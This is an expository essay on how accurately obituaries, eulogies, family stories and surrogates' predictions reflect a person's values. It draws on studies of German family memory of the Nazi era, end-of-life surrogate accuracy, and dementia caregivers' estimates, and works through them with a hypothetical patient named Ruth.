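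Markowitz and colleagues suggest that isolation made it harder for writers to describe how someone had cared for others. Tradition scores fell almost as far over the same three months, perhaps partly because church funerals were cancelled. Averaged over four years, benevolence was still 0.20 below its earlier level, while tradition was 0.17 above.

The shifts after other crises were much smaller. Security words declined by 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and achievement words by about 0.01 after the 2008 financial crisis. With hundreds of thousands of obituaries, even differences this small are statistically significant. But the researchers compared each period with only the two months before the crisis, so ordinary seasonal variation could produce changes of that size. They also found more benevolence in obituaries from New York State than from elsewhere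 after the 2001 attacks, but they compared only the levels after the attacks, so New Yorkers may always have written that way.

### Reading one obituary

The judge can learn little about Ruth from a phrase that nearly every family uses. About 76 of every 100 obituaries contain benevolence words. Suppose half of all people are devoted, meaning they put those close to them first. Even if all of their obituaries contain such words, only 50 of the 76 describe devoted people. Finding these words in Ruth's obituary would then raise the probability that she was devoted from 50% to at most 66%.

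Rarer words can be more informative. Only 30% of obituaries contain self-direction words, and the proportion falls with age. If families use them twice as often for people who prized their independence, one such word in Ruth's obituary raises the probability that she prized hers from 50% to 67%. If they use them four times as often, the probability rises to 80%. These ratios are assumptions, because nobody has compared obituaries with what the people in them said they valued.

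The judge could partly correct for period and genre by comparing Ruth's obituary with those of other women who died in the same year at about her age. Anything unusual in hers is more likely to come from Ruth or her daughter, but the comparison would not show which. If the daughter admires independence, an unusual emphasis on it may reflect her own values more than her mother's.

### What a eulogy is for

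In 2003, the communication researchers Adrianne Kunkel and Michael Robert Dennis proposed a framework in which eulogies console mourners by praising the dead person, presenting the loss in a way that makes it easier to bear, and helping listeners feel that their relationship with that person continues. On this account, a eulogist has good reasons to leave out faults and quarrels, even with no wish to deceive. A story about Ruth shouting at the neighbour who brought soup would serve none of these purposes unless her husband could make it funny.

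If nearly all eulogists leave out bad temper, its absence from Ruth's eulogy gives the judge almost no evidence about whether she was gentle or fierce. The husband also knows that the mourners understand this convention. They can discount the praise because they knew Ruth, but a judge who reads the speech a year later did not know her.

The judge can learn more from what the husband chose to praise. He could have consoled people by describing her cooking, her faith or her wit. If he spent most of the speech on her refusal to accept charity, that is some evidence of what stood out about her. The evidence is better if he described particular episodes that other people can confirm.

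### How widows and widowers remember a marriage

A surviving spouse is often the main informant about a dead person. The sociologist Helena Lopata reported in 1981 that many widows in the Chicago area idealised their late husbands, sometimes to the point of remembering them as faultless. Lopata called this "sanctification" and thought it helped widows rebuild their lives, because a husband remembered as a saint becomes a distant, understanding observer whose jealousy or disapproval the widow need not worry about. But some of the widows who described nearly perfect husbands may have had very good ones, and Lopata had no ratings from before the deaths to compare.

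Adding a comparison group only partly helps. Futterman, Gallagher and colleagues (1990) included one in *Retrospective Assessment of Marital Adjustment and Depression* and found that widowed people rated their marriages higher than the comparison group did, especially if they were depressed. The pattern was the same for men and women and changed only slightly over two and a half years. If idealisation explains the higher ratings, a learner cannot avoid it by waiting until the first months of grief are over.

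Researchers need to ask people about their marriages before either spouse dies, so that they can distinguish idealisation from marriages that were already happier. Suppose widowed people rate their marriages at 8 out of 10 and people who are still married rate theirs at 6.5. If the widowed people had given a 7 while their spouses were alive, and the still-married people had given 6.5 both times, bereavement would account for only 1 point of the 1.5-point gap. The remaining half point would be a difference that existed before the deaths.

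Carr (2006) explains in *Spousal Bereavement in Late Life* that most large American surveys that include widowed people were designed to study general health and well-being, and often lack detailed information about bereavement. The Changing Lives of Older Couples study is an exception. Researchers interviewed 1,532 married people aged 65 and over, then followed those whose spouses died. *Marital quality and psychological adjustment to widowhood among older adults* used these data to examine whether warmth, conflict and dependence in a marriage predicted how the survivor coped 6, 18 and 48 months after the death.

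People who had earlier reported more conflict in their marriages yearned less for their dead spouses, and widowhood was associated with greater anxiety among those who had depended heavily on their spouses. If people idealised their spouses, this did not erase the difference between good and bad marriages, at least in how much they missed them. But this analysis used the earlier ratings to predict grief, whereas a direct test of idealisation would ask widowed people to rate the same marriage again and compare the two ratings.

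If Ruth's husband remembers their marriage as happier than it was, he is most likely to mislead the judge about those of her values that concern the marriage. For example, he may remember only contented weekends with relatives and sincerely report that she loved those visits, although she made many of them to please him.

### How grandchildren retell a life

Once the people who remember someone first-hand have died, later learners have to rely on what those people told their children. The social psychologist Harald Welzer and his colleagues Moller and Tschuggnall (2002) studied how German families pass on stories about the Nazi period in *Opa war kein Nazi* ("Grandpa wasn't a Nazi"). They modelled their design on the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next and it comes out changed.

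They worked with 40 families, 30 in western Germany and 10 in the east. In individual interviews, they asked people who had lived through the period what they remembered best, and asked their children and grandchildren what those relatives had told them. They also showed each family ten minutes of amateur films from the 1930s and 1940s, then recorded the family talking together. The 142 individual interviews and 40 family conversations produced 2,535 stories.

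Many of these stories changed completely from one generation to the next. In later tellings, antisemites became resisters, Gestapo officers became protectors of Jews, and people who had refused to help displaced persons after the war "hid Jews" during it. In the best-known case, a grandmother who lived near the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp recalled trying to avoid housing former prisoners after the war. Her son told a different story, about a farm owner who had hidden someone escaping from the camp. The granddaughter combined the two and credited her grandmother with the rescue.

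Welzer and colleagues think such changes begin with gaps. When a story leaves unclear when or where something happened, or who was involved, listeners fill in the details from films, other people's stories and what they already believe about the teller. The emotional tone often stays the same while the facts change to fit what makes most sense to the listener. In the recorded conversations, relatives almost never asked questions such as "What did you do there?" or "Why were those people shot?"

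Two of the older people spoke openly about killings they had committed. None of their children or grandchildren mentioned the killings when interviewed alone, and Welzer and colleagues write as though the relatives had never heard about them. But the relatives may have remembered and not wanted to tell a stranger. A learner who asks the grandchildren will miss the killings in either case, although a direct question might reveal them if the grandchildren are keeping quiet out of loyalty.

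These changes alter the values a learner would infer. The granddaughter's version, about hiding a fugitive, would lead a learner to infer courage and compassion, but the original episode, a refusal to lodge a former prisoner, showed neither.

### Why the stories improve in a particular direction

Grandchildren have reason to think well of a grandparent they love, but they judge what is good by the standards of their own society. Welzer and colleagues argue that learning about Nazi crimes increased people's need to clear their own relatives. Younger Germans had learned a lot about the crimes at school, and they took even slight hints as evidence that their grandparents had been on the right side. Knowing more history therefore did not correct the family story, and may have made it less accurate.

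DGB-Bildungswerk Thüringen's *Opa war kein Nazi*, a teaching sheet on the research, reports that if present-day memories were accurate, about 26% of adults in the Nazi era would have helped people the regime persecuted, 13% would have been active in the resistance, and only 1% would have taken part in crimes. Franz (2026), in *War Opa (oder Oma) ein Nazi*, cites the usual estimate that fewer than 1% actively resisted. Different definitions of resistance are unlikely to explain a gap of more than tenfold.

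Public opinion can also discourage a flattering story. Pohn-Lauggas studied an Austrian family who could draw on only one public account of the period, a national one that disowned resistance to Nazism and played down Austrians' part in its crimes. A family gains little there by remembering a resister. A learner therefore needs to know both how fond the teller was of the person and which values the teller's society admires. If Ruth's great-grandchildren live when people prize independence more than family duty, they may explain her six years of nursing as a stubborn refusal to let strangers interfere.

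### What the German study leaves open

The families who took part were not typical. The researchers found them through acquaintances, approached about 150, interviewed 43 and could use 40. Most refusals came from the middle generation. Welzer and colleagues acknowledge that they studied families who could talk about the Nazi past, and Wachsmuth, who interviewed three-generation families in both parts of Germany, makes the same point. Families that never discuss the subject may have fewer embellished stories and more complete gaps.

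The study also compares the grandchildren's versions with what the grandparents said, not what they did. The grandparents had reasons to make themselves look better, and had had more than fifty years to do so. Welzer and colleagues note that Saul Padover, an American officer who questioned Germans in 1944 and 1945, met very few even then who admitted to having supported the regime. The grandchildren's stories may therefore differ more from the events than from the grandparents' accounts.

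Not all grandchildren protect their grandparents. *Opa Was a Nazi* (Mueller Dembling, 2011) discusses films and novels that contradict the picture in Welzer's study. In the documentary *Winterkinder*, Jens Schanze looks into the life of his grandfather, a Nazi functionary in Poland, and patiently questions his mother, who still thinks of her father as good. Malte Ludin argues on camera with his sister about their father, Hitler's envoy to Slovakia, whom Czechoslovakia later executed as a war criminal. She insists on her right to see him as she does. Film-makers who investigate their own families are unusual, but both men had gone to the archives, which most of the grandchildren in Welzer's study presumably had not.

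### When a record turns up

One family in the German study, the Meiers, found a chronicle that a great-grandfather had left, and it contradicted what they had believed about him. His grandchildren found this harder to accept than his children did. Welzer and colleagues point out that the grandchildren had known him at a different time of his life, and in a closer relationship with less conflict. The Meiers' case suggests that uncomplicated affection can make it harder to revise a view of someone, even for a more distant generation.

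Many more German families can now make such discoveries. In March 2026, a new tool opened the Nazi party's membership files to online searches. The files are almost complete and list somewhere between 8.5 million and just over 10 million people. Franz describes how a story about a grandfather who opposed the regime can be discredited within seconds. Walter, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Gedenkanstoß [Call to remember]-MEMO study* surveyed 3,000 people in Germany and concluded that families still know little about their own involvement in the period.

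Researchers could also use the files to measure families' errors about people who have died. They could ask a few thousand people whether a grandparent belonged to the party, check the answers against the cards, and count how many people wrongly said yes and how many wrongly said no. The error rate would cover only one fact about one period, and it might not apply to other families or to less sensitive subjects.

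It would also leave open what the grandparents valued. Franz notes that many people outside the party also committed crimes, and quotes the historian Sybille Steinbacher, who points out that a card does not show why a person joined. Someone may have joined out of conviction, ambition or fear, just as Ruth may have nursed her mother out of devotion or for lack of money. Many of the families Welzer and colleagues interviewed already believed that their relative "had to" join, an explanation they could keep even if a card were found.

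## Tests of relatives' predictions of medical choices

The Nazi party's files could show whether a family is wrong about one fact from the past. With living people, researchers can test something much closer to what Ruth's doctor needs, by comparing relatives' predictions with competent patients' answers about imagined illnesses. For instance, in *Surrogate Decision Making*, Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014) had people in Switzerland imagine that an accident had left them in a persistent vegetative state and that they then caught pneumonia. The researchers asked them, "would you want to be treated with antibiotics?", and their relatives predicted the answer in another room.

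### How often relatives are right

The estimate that surrogates are right 68% of the time comes from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006), which pooled 16 studies of this kind. The studies presented 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 paired answers. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not help either.

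Later results are similar. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 papers, most of which tested surrogates' predictions. In studies that reported percentages, the median accuracy was 71%, with half of the results between 64% and 75% and a full range of 33% to 100%. According to *Family decision making at end of life*, an older review of 51 studies, relatives predict more accurately when the scenario is extreme and when they have to give a definite answer.

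Doctors are not a better source. Shalowitz and colleagues note that in several studies physicians predicted patients' choices less accurately than surrogates did.

### What 68% is worth

Relatives' 68% accuracy may not reflect knowledge of the patient, even though a coin toss would get only half of yes-or-no answers right. If 70% of patients refuse a treatment, a stranger who always predicts refusal will be right 70% of the time.

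Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, which used no information about the individual. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could apply the rule, it was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

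Despite the tie, relatives may have known something about the patients as individuals, because a relative and a rule can be equally accurate overall while being right about different people. Correctly predicting the choices of patients who disagree with the majority would show individual knowledge. A study of emergency stroke treatment, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, makes it possible to examine those predictions. In one scenario, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment.

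| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts "wants it" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate predicts "refuses it" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right about 192 of the 200 patients, or 96%. Predicting that every patient would want the drug would have been right for 195. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

Researchers often use a statistic called kappa to allow for this:

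kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates answered yes, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.975² + 0.025², or 95.1%, and kappa is 0.18. Over all four stroke scenarios, raw agreement was 76.5%, but kappa ranged from −0.02 to 0.18. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, though, a single response can change kappa substantially. If the surrogates had identified one more of the five patients who said no, it would have risen to about 0.35.

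Accuracy also depends heavily on which questions researchers choose. Frey and colleagues used 24 scenarios, which they divided afterwards into three groups of eight. Predictions were right about 85% of the time where more than two thirds of patients wanted treatment, 70% where more than two thirds refused it, and 60% where patients were more evenly split. The last group matters most to a learner, because knowing what people generally want helps little there. Researchers could get almost any accuracy between 60% and 85% by changing the mix of scenarios.

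### Errors in both directions

The drop from 85% to 70% suggests that relatives lean towards predicting that patients want treatment. Frey and colleagues checked this with signal detection analysis, which measures separately how well people can tell two cases apart and how readily they give one of the answers. Relatives could distinguish patients who wanted treatment from those who did not, but when in doubt they tended to predict that the patient wanted it.

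Relatives may lean further when they decide than when they predict. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, recruited 153 people in Britain who were in romantic relationships. Participants imagined a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment that would either restore the patient's health or leave them bedbound or unaware. The chance of success varied from 90% to 10%. They chose for themselves, predicted what their partner would choose, and chose on their partner's behalf.

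Participants' predictions of their partners' choices were close to the choices they made for themselves. But they would accept the treatment for their partner at a chance of success about 7 percentage points lower than for themselves, and about 5 points lower than they thought their partner would accept. Batteux and colleagues didn't question the partners, so they could not tell whether the predictions were right. Their result does show that a surrogate's decision can differ from what the surrogate thinks the patient wants. A doctor who asks "What should we do?" should therefore expect relatives to favor treatment more than if the question were "What would Ruth say if she could?"

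In other studies the errors go in the opposite direction. For *Advance Care Planning in Dementia* (2016), Harrison Dening, King and colleagues interviewed 60 people in England with early dementia who could still make their own decisions, and a family carer or friend of each. They asked each patient about three treatments in three situations, and asked the carer or friend to predict the patient's answers.

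| Situation and treatment | Patients who wanted it | Carers who predicted that | Agreement within pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's health: antibiotics | 98% | 95% | 71% |
| Today's health: resuscitation | 88% | 83% | 63% |
| Today's health: tube feeding | 65% | 51% | 20% |
| Coma after a stroke: antibiotics | 47% | 29% | 22% |
| Coma after a stroke: resuscitation | 33% | 17% | 42% |
| Coma after a stroke: tube feeding | 38% | 27% | 44% |
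| Advanced cancer: antibiotics | 47% | 56% | 24% |
| Advanced cancer: resuscitation | 30% | 32% | 27% |
| Advanced cancer: tube feeding | 37% | 37% | 39% |

The last column cannot be compared with the 68% in the pooled studies. If 98% of patients wanted antibiotics and 95% of carers predicted it, at least 93% of pairs must have agreed on a simple yes or no. The published figure is 71%, so it evidently depends on finer distinctions, such as between "definitely" and "probably" wanting a treatment.

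In the coma scenario, the carers underestimated the share of patients who wanted treatment by 11 to 18 percentage points. In the cancer scenario, they were nearly right as a group about how many patients wanted resuscitation and tube feeding, but they seldom predicted what the person they cared for wanted. For resuscitation, agreement within pairs was 27%, below the 32% expected by chance.

Some of the disagreement may have come from the patients. Harrison Dening and colleagues point out that people with dementia find it hard to picture themselves in a future illness. Between 10% and 12% of the patients were unsure about most of the treatments in the coma and cancer scenarios. The carers' distress, the burden of care and the quality of the relationship had no detectable effect on agreement, though a study of 60 pairs could easily have missed one.

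Because the direction of the error varies across groups and situations, Ruth's doctor cannot adjust her husband's answer by a standard amount. He can at least check whether relatives in the studies most like her case predicted more treatment than patients wanted, or less.

### Predicting oneself

Most of these studies count errors without explaining them. The best-supported explanation is projection, in which relatives attribute their own wishes to the patient.

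A relative's prediction that matches the relative's own wishes is weak evidence of projection, because spouses, for example, often want the same things, and a correct prediction will then match the predictor's own choice. A better test compares each prediction with both people's real answers. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues did this in 2001 with 60 students who predicted a parent's choices, and with 361 elderly outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. In both groups, the predictions were closer to the surrogate's own wishes than to the other person's. Most of the errors came from surrogates wrongly attributing their own preference to the patient.

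The pattern also appears in larger and sicker groups. Moorman, Hauser and Carr (2007), in *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses’ End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?*, used data from 2,750 American couples in their mid-sixties. People were wrong about their spouse's preferences 13% of the time in a scenario about cognitive impairment and 26% in one about physical pain, and they projected their own preferences onto the spouse. Marks and Arkes (2008) studied seriously ill patients and found a slightly different mistake: surrogates' errors often matched what they wanted for the patient, which can differ from what they would want for themselves. Ruth's husband might refuse a ventilator for himself, want one for Ruth because he can't face losing her, and report that she would want it.

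### Ranking 47 statements

Yes-or-no questions about treatment cover only a small part of what people care about at the end of life. Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, tested predictions of something closer to values. They recruited 90 pairs of relatives from the staff, outpatients and visitors of a hospital in Riyadh: 30 married couples, 30 parents with an adult child and 30 pairs of siblings. Each person sorted 47 statements, such as "I don't want to die alone", into nine categories from lowest to highest priority, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would.

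The predicted rankings correlated 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking, but only 0.42 with the ranking the relative had really given. Hammami and colleagues then adjusted the second figure for the predictor's own ranking, to see how well people predicted the ways in which their relative differed from them. The correlation fell to 0.26. Since

(0.42 − 0.26) ÷ 0.42 = 38%

they conclude that 38% of the accuracy came from shared background rather than knowledge of the particular person.

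That percentage is less exact than it looks. If a husband and wife both put dignity first, and he knows her view because she has told him many times, the adjustment removes this knowledge along with any lucky guesses. The figure also depends on the scale. Statisticians often square correlations to measure how much variation two rankings share, and squaring them here would make the drop 62%.

The same three correlations support a more telling comparison. The usual formula for such an adjustment is

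adjusted correlation = (*a* − *b* × *c*) ÷ √((1 − *b*²) × (1 − *c*²))

where *a* is 0.42, *b* is 0.68, and *c* is the correlation between the two relatives' own rankings. For the result to be 0.26, *c* has to be about 0.36. This is rough, because it treats averages over many pairs as if they described one pair. But it means that someone who handed in their own ranking as the prediction would have scored about 0.36, and by trying to think like their relative people raised this only to 0.42.

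They overestimated how well they knew their relative's healthcare preferences. Their average confidence in deciding for their relative was 3.35 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 75% said they were familiar or very familiar with those preferences. More confident people did slightly better on the adjusted measure (the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.18), but confidence had no detectable connection with how well they predicted which outcomes their relative would find unacceptable.

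Spouses were the most confident, but siblings did better on some measures. Hammami and colleagues grouped the rankings into seven types of outlook and checked whether each prediction fell into the same type as the relative's real ranking. Siblings' predictions matched 55% of the time, compared with 38% for spouses and 32% for parents and children. Participants also predicted whether their relative would accept each of four conditions, including life in a nursing home until death. Siblings got all four right 67% of the time, compared with 55% for spouses and 35% for parents and children.

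This result is some evidence against most legal rankings, which put a spouse or an adult child ahead of a sibling, but it is not strong enough to overturn them because the correlations were similar in all three kinds of pair. The siblings were also about 32 years old on average, and more than a fifth lived with a sibling, whereas Ruth's brother is much older and has seen her mainly at holidays for decades.

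On average, people overestimated how much their relative wanted not to die alone, to learn of approaching death from family rather than a doctor, and to have family present when doctors discussed the illness. They underestimated the wish for a member of the clergy at the end. These errors averaged less than one point on the nine-point scale, but they suggest that relatives exaggerate how much a person wants from their family. The brother's claim that family came before everything for Ruth would fit this pattern. Spouses, parents and children, but not siblings, also overestimated how much their relative wanted to live longer regardless of medical condition.

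These participants were mostly healthy volunteers with an average age of 35, and none was making a real decision. Distress at a bedside might make projection worse, but couples who have lived with an illness for years may have talked about it more than these participants had.

### Why projection can help

A relative who knows nothing specific about the patient has to guess, and may reasonably base the guess on their own wishes. Families share a religion, an income and a history, and people often marry someone with similar views. Fagerlin and colleagues found that surrogates' predictions were right more often when they matched the surrogate's own wishes. So when Ruth's husband says she would choose differently from him, the doctor shouldn't assume he knows something specific about her wishes.

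How much projection helps depends on how alike two people are. Suppose 75% of people would refuse a treatment, and husbands and wives agree no more often than strangers. A husband who predicts that his wife would choose as he would is right 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Always predicting refusal would be right 75% of the time. If couples instead agree in 80% of cases, projection is right 80% of the time and beats always predicting refusal.

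| Husband's own choice | Projection is right if couples are no more alike than strangers | Projection is right if couples agree in 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Would refuse (75% of husbands) | 75% | 87% |
| Would accept (25% of husbands) | 25% | 60% |
| All husbands | 62.5% | 80% |

In both cases, projection distorts predictions most when the person making them has unusual wishes. The doctor can check whether this applies to Ruth's husband by asking what he would want for himself. If he would accept a ventilator where most people would refuse it, and says Ruth would accept it too, the doctor should ask what she said or did that makes him think so.

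### Talking about it beforehand

*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto and colleagues, 2001) tested whether relatives predict patients' choices better once patients have shared their wishes. The randomised trial included 401 older outpatients and the surrogates they had chosen. In the control group, surrogates made their predictions without help. In the other four groups, they first read a directive that the patient had filled in, about either specific illnesses or general values, and in two of these groups they also discussed it with the patient. None of the four groups predicted significantly better than the control group, though discussion did make some pairs feel that the surrogate understood the patient better.

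Even a clear directive is an imperfect guide to what a patient will say, because patients' own answers change over time and several choices may fit the same general values. This may partly explain the surprising finding that reading someone's written instructions did not help predict their choices.

Other research is more encouraging. In a 1998 study of 300 patient-surrogate pairs that Clayton and colleagues summarise, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high if the patient had spoken to the surrogate in detail about end-of-life care. However, families who have such conversations may also differ in other ways. For example, the odds were also higher when the patient or surrogate had finished high school. In a smaller 1997 study, surrogates who listened to the patient discuss their values with a researcher predicted better than those who did not.

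Conversation affects relatives' confidence in their answers more clearly than it affects their accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* reviews research in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were less likely to say they didn't know them, but were not significantly more accurate. Batteux and colleagues found that people who had talked to their partner about the end of life felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt this were more confident in their decisions. But they were no more likely than others to choose what they thought their partner would choose. An informant who says "we talked about this" may therefore seem more reliable to the doctor without being more accurate. The doctor will learn more by asking what Ruth said, when, and about which situation.

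Some conversations may fail because the patient and the relative picture different things. If Ruth said she could never live in a nursing home, she may have been thinking of the one her friend was in. In a study of 14 pairs in Clayton and colleagues' review, all the surrogates who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with 33% of those who only heard a description. The study is far too small to rely on, but the idea deserves a proper trial.

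Newer programmes bring the patient and relative together to discuss their disagreements openly. The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Dyadic Advance Care Planning* found only that these programmes may improve agreement. It found firmer evidence that participants were more likely to complete an advance directive, with about 7.6 times the odds, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 40.6. They also had 2.4 times the odds of raising the subject with their doctors. A directive may help the doctor more as the patient's own statement than as a way of training relatives to predict the patient's choices.

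### Asking the whole family

If one relative is wrong a third of the time, several might correct each other. Frey and colleagues tested this in 64 families, picking one member at random to play the patient. The others, about three per family, separately predicted the patient's choices in the 24 scenarios, then discussed the scenarios and agreed on answers. The researchers also worked out the majority vote of the separate predictions.

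| Who made the prediction | Correct |
|---|---|
| The relative the patient had chosen | 68% |
| The relative the law would appoint | 70% |
| The family after discussion | 71% |
| The family by majority vote | 72% |
| A relative picked at random | 67% |

The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If three relatives are each right 67% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 75% of the time, so the gain would be limited even in good conditions. Relatives also make some of the same errors, and families with an even number of members often split equally.

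Votes tied in 17% of cases, and Frey and colleagues counted ties as votes against treatment because they expected relatives to favor treatment. When they counted ties as votes for treatment instead, the result was treatment in 81% of cases, although patients wanted it in only 53%, and accuracy fell to 64%. The default for cases of doubt can therefore matter more than the number of relatives who take part.

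Group decisions did have an advantage in the scenarios that divided patients most evenly, where only discussion and voting did better than chance at distinguishing patients who wanted treatment from those who did not. If people like Ruth disagree about cases like hers, the doctor has some reason to hear her husband, daughter and brother together as well as separately.

### How much say patients want their relatives to have

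Under substituted judgment, a wrong prediction is a failure, but many patients would be less strict because they care about who decides as well as what is decided. Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 older people recruited in retirement homes to rank six ways of deciding for an incapacitated patient. About half imagined being the patient and the rest a relative. Both groups ranked a surrogate chosen by the patient first, followed by a family discussion and a family vote. They ranked a statistical prediction based on similar patients last, although such predictions had been as accurate as surrogates' in earlier studies.

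Patients differ in how much discretion they want to give others. Hammami and colleagues asked participants how doctors should make decisions for them if they were unconscious. About 38% wanted doctors to rely mainly on the patient's wishes, 43% wanted the patient's wishes and the family's judgment to count equally, and 19% wanted doctors to rely mainly on what the family thought best. Only 13% wanted their own wishes followed regardless of the family's opinion. Hammami and colleagues also cite a study in which 67% of US veterans wanted doctors to treat their advance directives as general guidelines rather than binding instructions.

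Relatives often want this discretion too. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Most welcomed the idea of a preference predictor, but many thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. Five would not use one because they based their decisions on what was best for the patient, not on what the patient would have chosen.

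These wishes are relevant to who should have authority over Ruth's treatment, but they do not make her husband's prediction better evidence of what she wanted. If Ruth trusted him to decide, the doctor can respect her by following his decision even if she would have chosen differently. A judge or biographer trying to learn what she valued cannot treat that permission as evidence that his prediction is correct.

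The doctor also needs to know whether Ruth would have left the decision to her husband. When Hammami and colleagues had people predict how much say their relative would want the family to have, only about 47% picked the right one of five options. In the scenario where the relative was unconscious, the mistakes were almost evenly divided between giving the relative's own wishes too much weight and too little. The husband's belief that Ruth would have let him decide is therefore another prediction the doctor has to check, preferably against something she said to someone else.

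## Tests of relatives' knowledge of everyday values and character

Few people ever have to decide about a ventilator, so relatives have little experience to go on when they predict such a choice. They have far more experience of how the person behaves in daily life. Ruth's husband has seen hundreds of times how she reacts when someone offers to carry her shopping or when relatives come to stay, so he might know what matters to her from day to day much better than he knows what she would choose in intensive care.

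Researchers have tested relatives' knowledge of a person's everyday values and character mostly in families living with dementia. People in the early and middle stages can usually still say what they care about, while their relatives are already starting to make decisions for them.

### What caregivers underrate

In 2011, Reamy and colleagues interviewed 266 people with mild to moderate dementia, along with a family caregiver for each. They asked about five values: autonomy, not being a burden, control, family and safety. Each person with dementia rated how much these mattered to them, and the caregiver estimated those ratings. On average, caregivers underestimated the importance of all five.

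WHYY's *Caregivers, those they care for don't see eye to eye* reported that the study showed caregivers often don't know what is important to the people they look after. That claim is stronger than the averages support, because a caregiver who rates everything slightly too low can still know which values matter most.

A smaller hospital study suggests that caregivers may get the order wrong as well. Miller (2016), in *Planning for Dementia Care Together*, questioned 42 patients with mild to moderate dementia in a university hospital in the American Pacific Northwest. Miller separately questioned the relative most involved in each patient's care. They rated items such as coming and going as one pleases from 1 (not at all important to the patient) to 3 (very important). Miller reports the average for each pair and the gap within it, which together give these ratings:

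| Value | Patients' own rating | Caregivers' estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and quality of care | 2.63 | 2.37 | 0.26 |
| Not being a burden | 2.62 | 2.13 | 0.49 |
| Autonomy | 2.53 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| Social interactions | 2.40 | 2.19 | 0.21 |

Caregivers would produce a gap of 0.49 by marking about half of the items one step too low. Patients rated not being a burden almost as highly as safety, but caregivers rated it well below safety. Caregivers also rated it lowest of the four, though their last three ratings are so close together that their order could be chance.

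A mistake like this could change what Ruth's doctor decides. If Ruth wanted above all to avoid burdening her family, she might accept a nursing home that her daughter thinks she would hate.

The patients' answers were rather inconsistent. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well answers to related items agree, was between 0.50 and 0.62 for patients, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Random inconsistency probably didn't create the gap, because ratings near the top of a scale have more room to fall than to rise. But it makes it harder to tell which families have the largest gaps.

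The same patients and caregivers agreed closely about how involved the patient was in everyday decisions, which is easier to observe. On average, both groups said the patient was "somewhat" involved, and their answers correlated at 0.76 after Miller allowed for measurement error. Caregivers apparently knew more about what patients did than about how much it mattered to them.

Underestimating a value may also affect how a family treats the patient. When caregivers thought the patient cared more about autonomy, both caregiver and patient reported that the patient was more involved in decisions. Miller questioned everyone only once, so the caregiver's belief could be a cause or a result of the patient's involvement. A caregiver who thinks a patient no longer cares about making decisions may stop asking, and a patient who isn't asked has fewer chances to show that they do care.

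### Which relatives underestimate

Most families did better in *Care Values in Dementia*, a larger study that combined data from 228 pairs who had joined trials of care-planning programmes in the community. The average gap was 0.15 points for both not being a burden and who helps with care, and 0.11 for social activities. There was no detectable gap for autonomy. These people had milder dementia than Miller's patients, and none was in hospital. Families who volunteer to plan care together may also get on better than most.

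A statistical method that looks for subgroups sorted the pairs into two groups. About three quarters of the pairs had what the researchers called a "shared understanding", and in the rest the caregiver clearly underestimated how much the person's values mattered to them. The groups differed most on not being a burden, where the average gap was 0.02 in the larger group and 0.57 in the smaller one.

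Applying the same correction to every caregiver would therefore work badly, and a learner has to work out which group each caregiver belongs to. If it added the overall average shortfall of 0.15 to every caregiver's rating of this value, ratings from the larger group would be about 0.13 too high, and those from the smaller group would still be 0.42 too low.

Caregivers who felt more resentment and other strain in their relationship with the person were more likely to be in the group that underestimated. Each extra point of strain, on a scale from 1 to 4, multiplied the odds by 3.2 among otherwise similar pairs. Caregivers rarely differed by a whole point. A more typical difference of 0.6 points doubles the odds, which would raise a 25% chance of being in that group to 40%. A strained relationship is a reason to ask more questions, though most caregivers who report somewhat more strain than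 average would still be in the larger group.

Miller also found larger gaps about safety when caregivers reported more strain, and larger gaps about autonomy when they reported fewer good moments with the patient. Miller tested four predictors against each of three values, making twelve comparisons on only 42 pairs, so either result could be due to chance. The larger study makes the link with strain more believable.

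Reamy and colleagues found that the gaps were mainly associated with how involved the caregiver believed the person was in making decisions. Race was also associated with the gaps for control and safety. The study of 228 pairs found no link between race and being in the underestimating group, but about four fifths of its participants were white.

Relatives' odds of underestimating the person's values were 3.5 times as high when the person had a formal diagnosis of dementia, even after the researchers adjusted for the person's score on a short cognitive test. They suggest that the diagnosis itself may lower relatives' view of what the person values, because it confirms that the decline is irreversible. The diagnosis may also reflect symptoms that the short test misses.

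The label "shared understanding" somewhat overstates the agreement. Across all 228 pairs, the caregiver's and the person's ratings correlated at 0.49 for social activities and 0.38 for autonomy, but only 0.24 for not being a burden and 0.11 for who helps with care. Most people rated these values highly, so a caregiver could come close to the person's ratings by giving the usual answer, as relatives could with medical choices.

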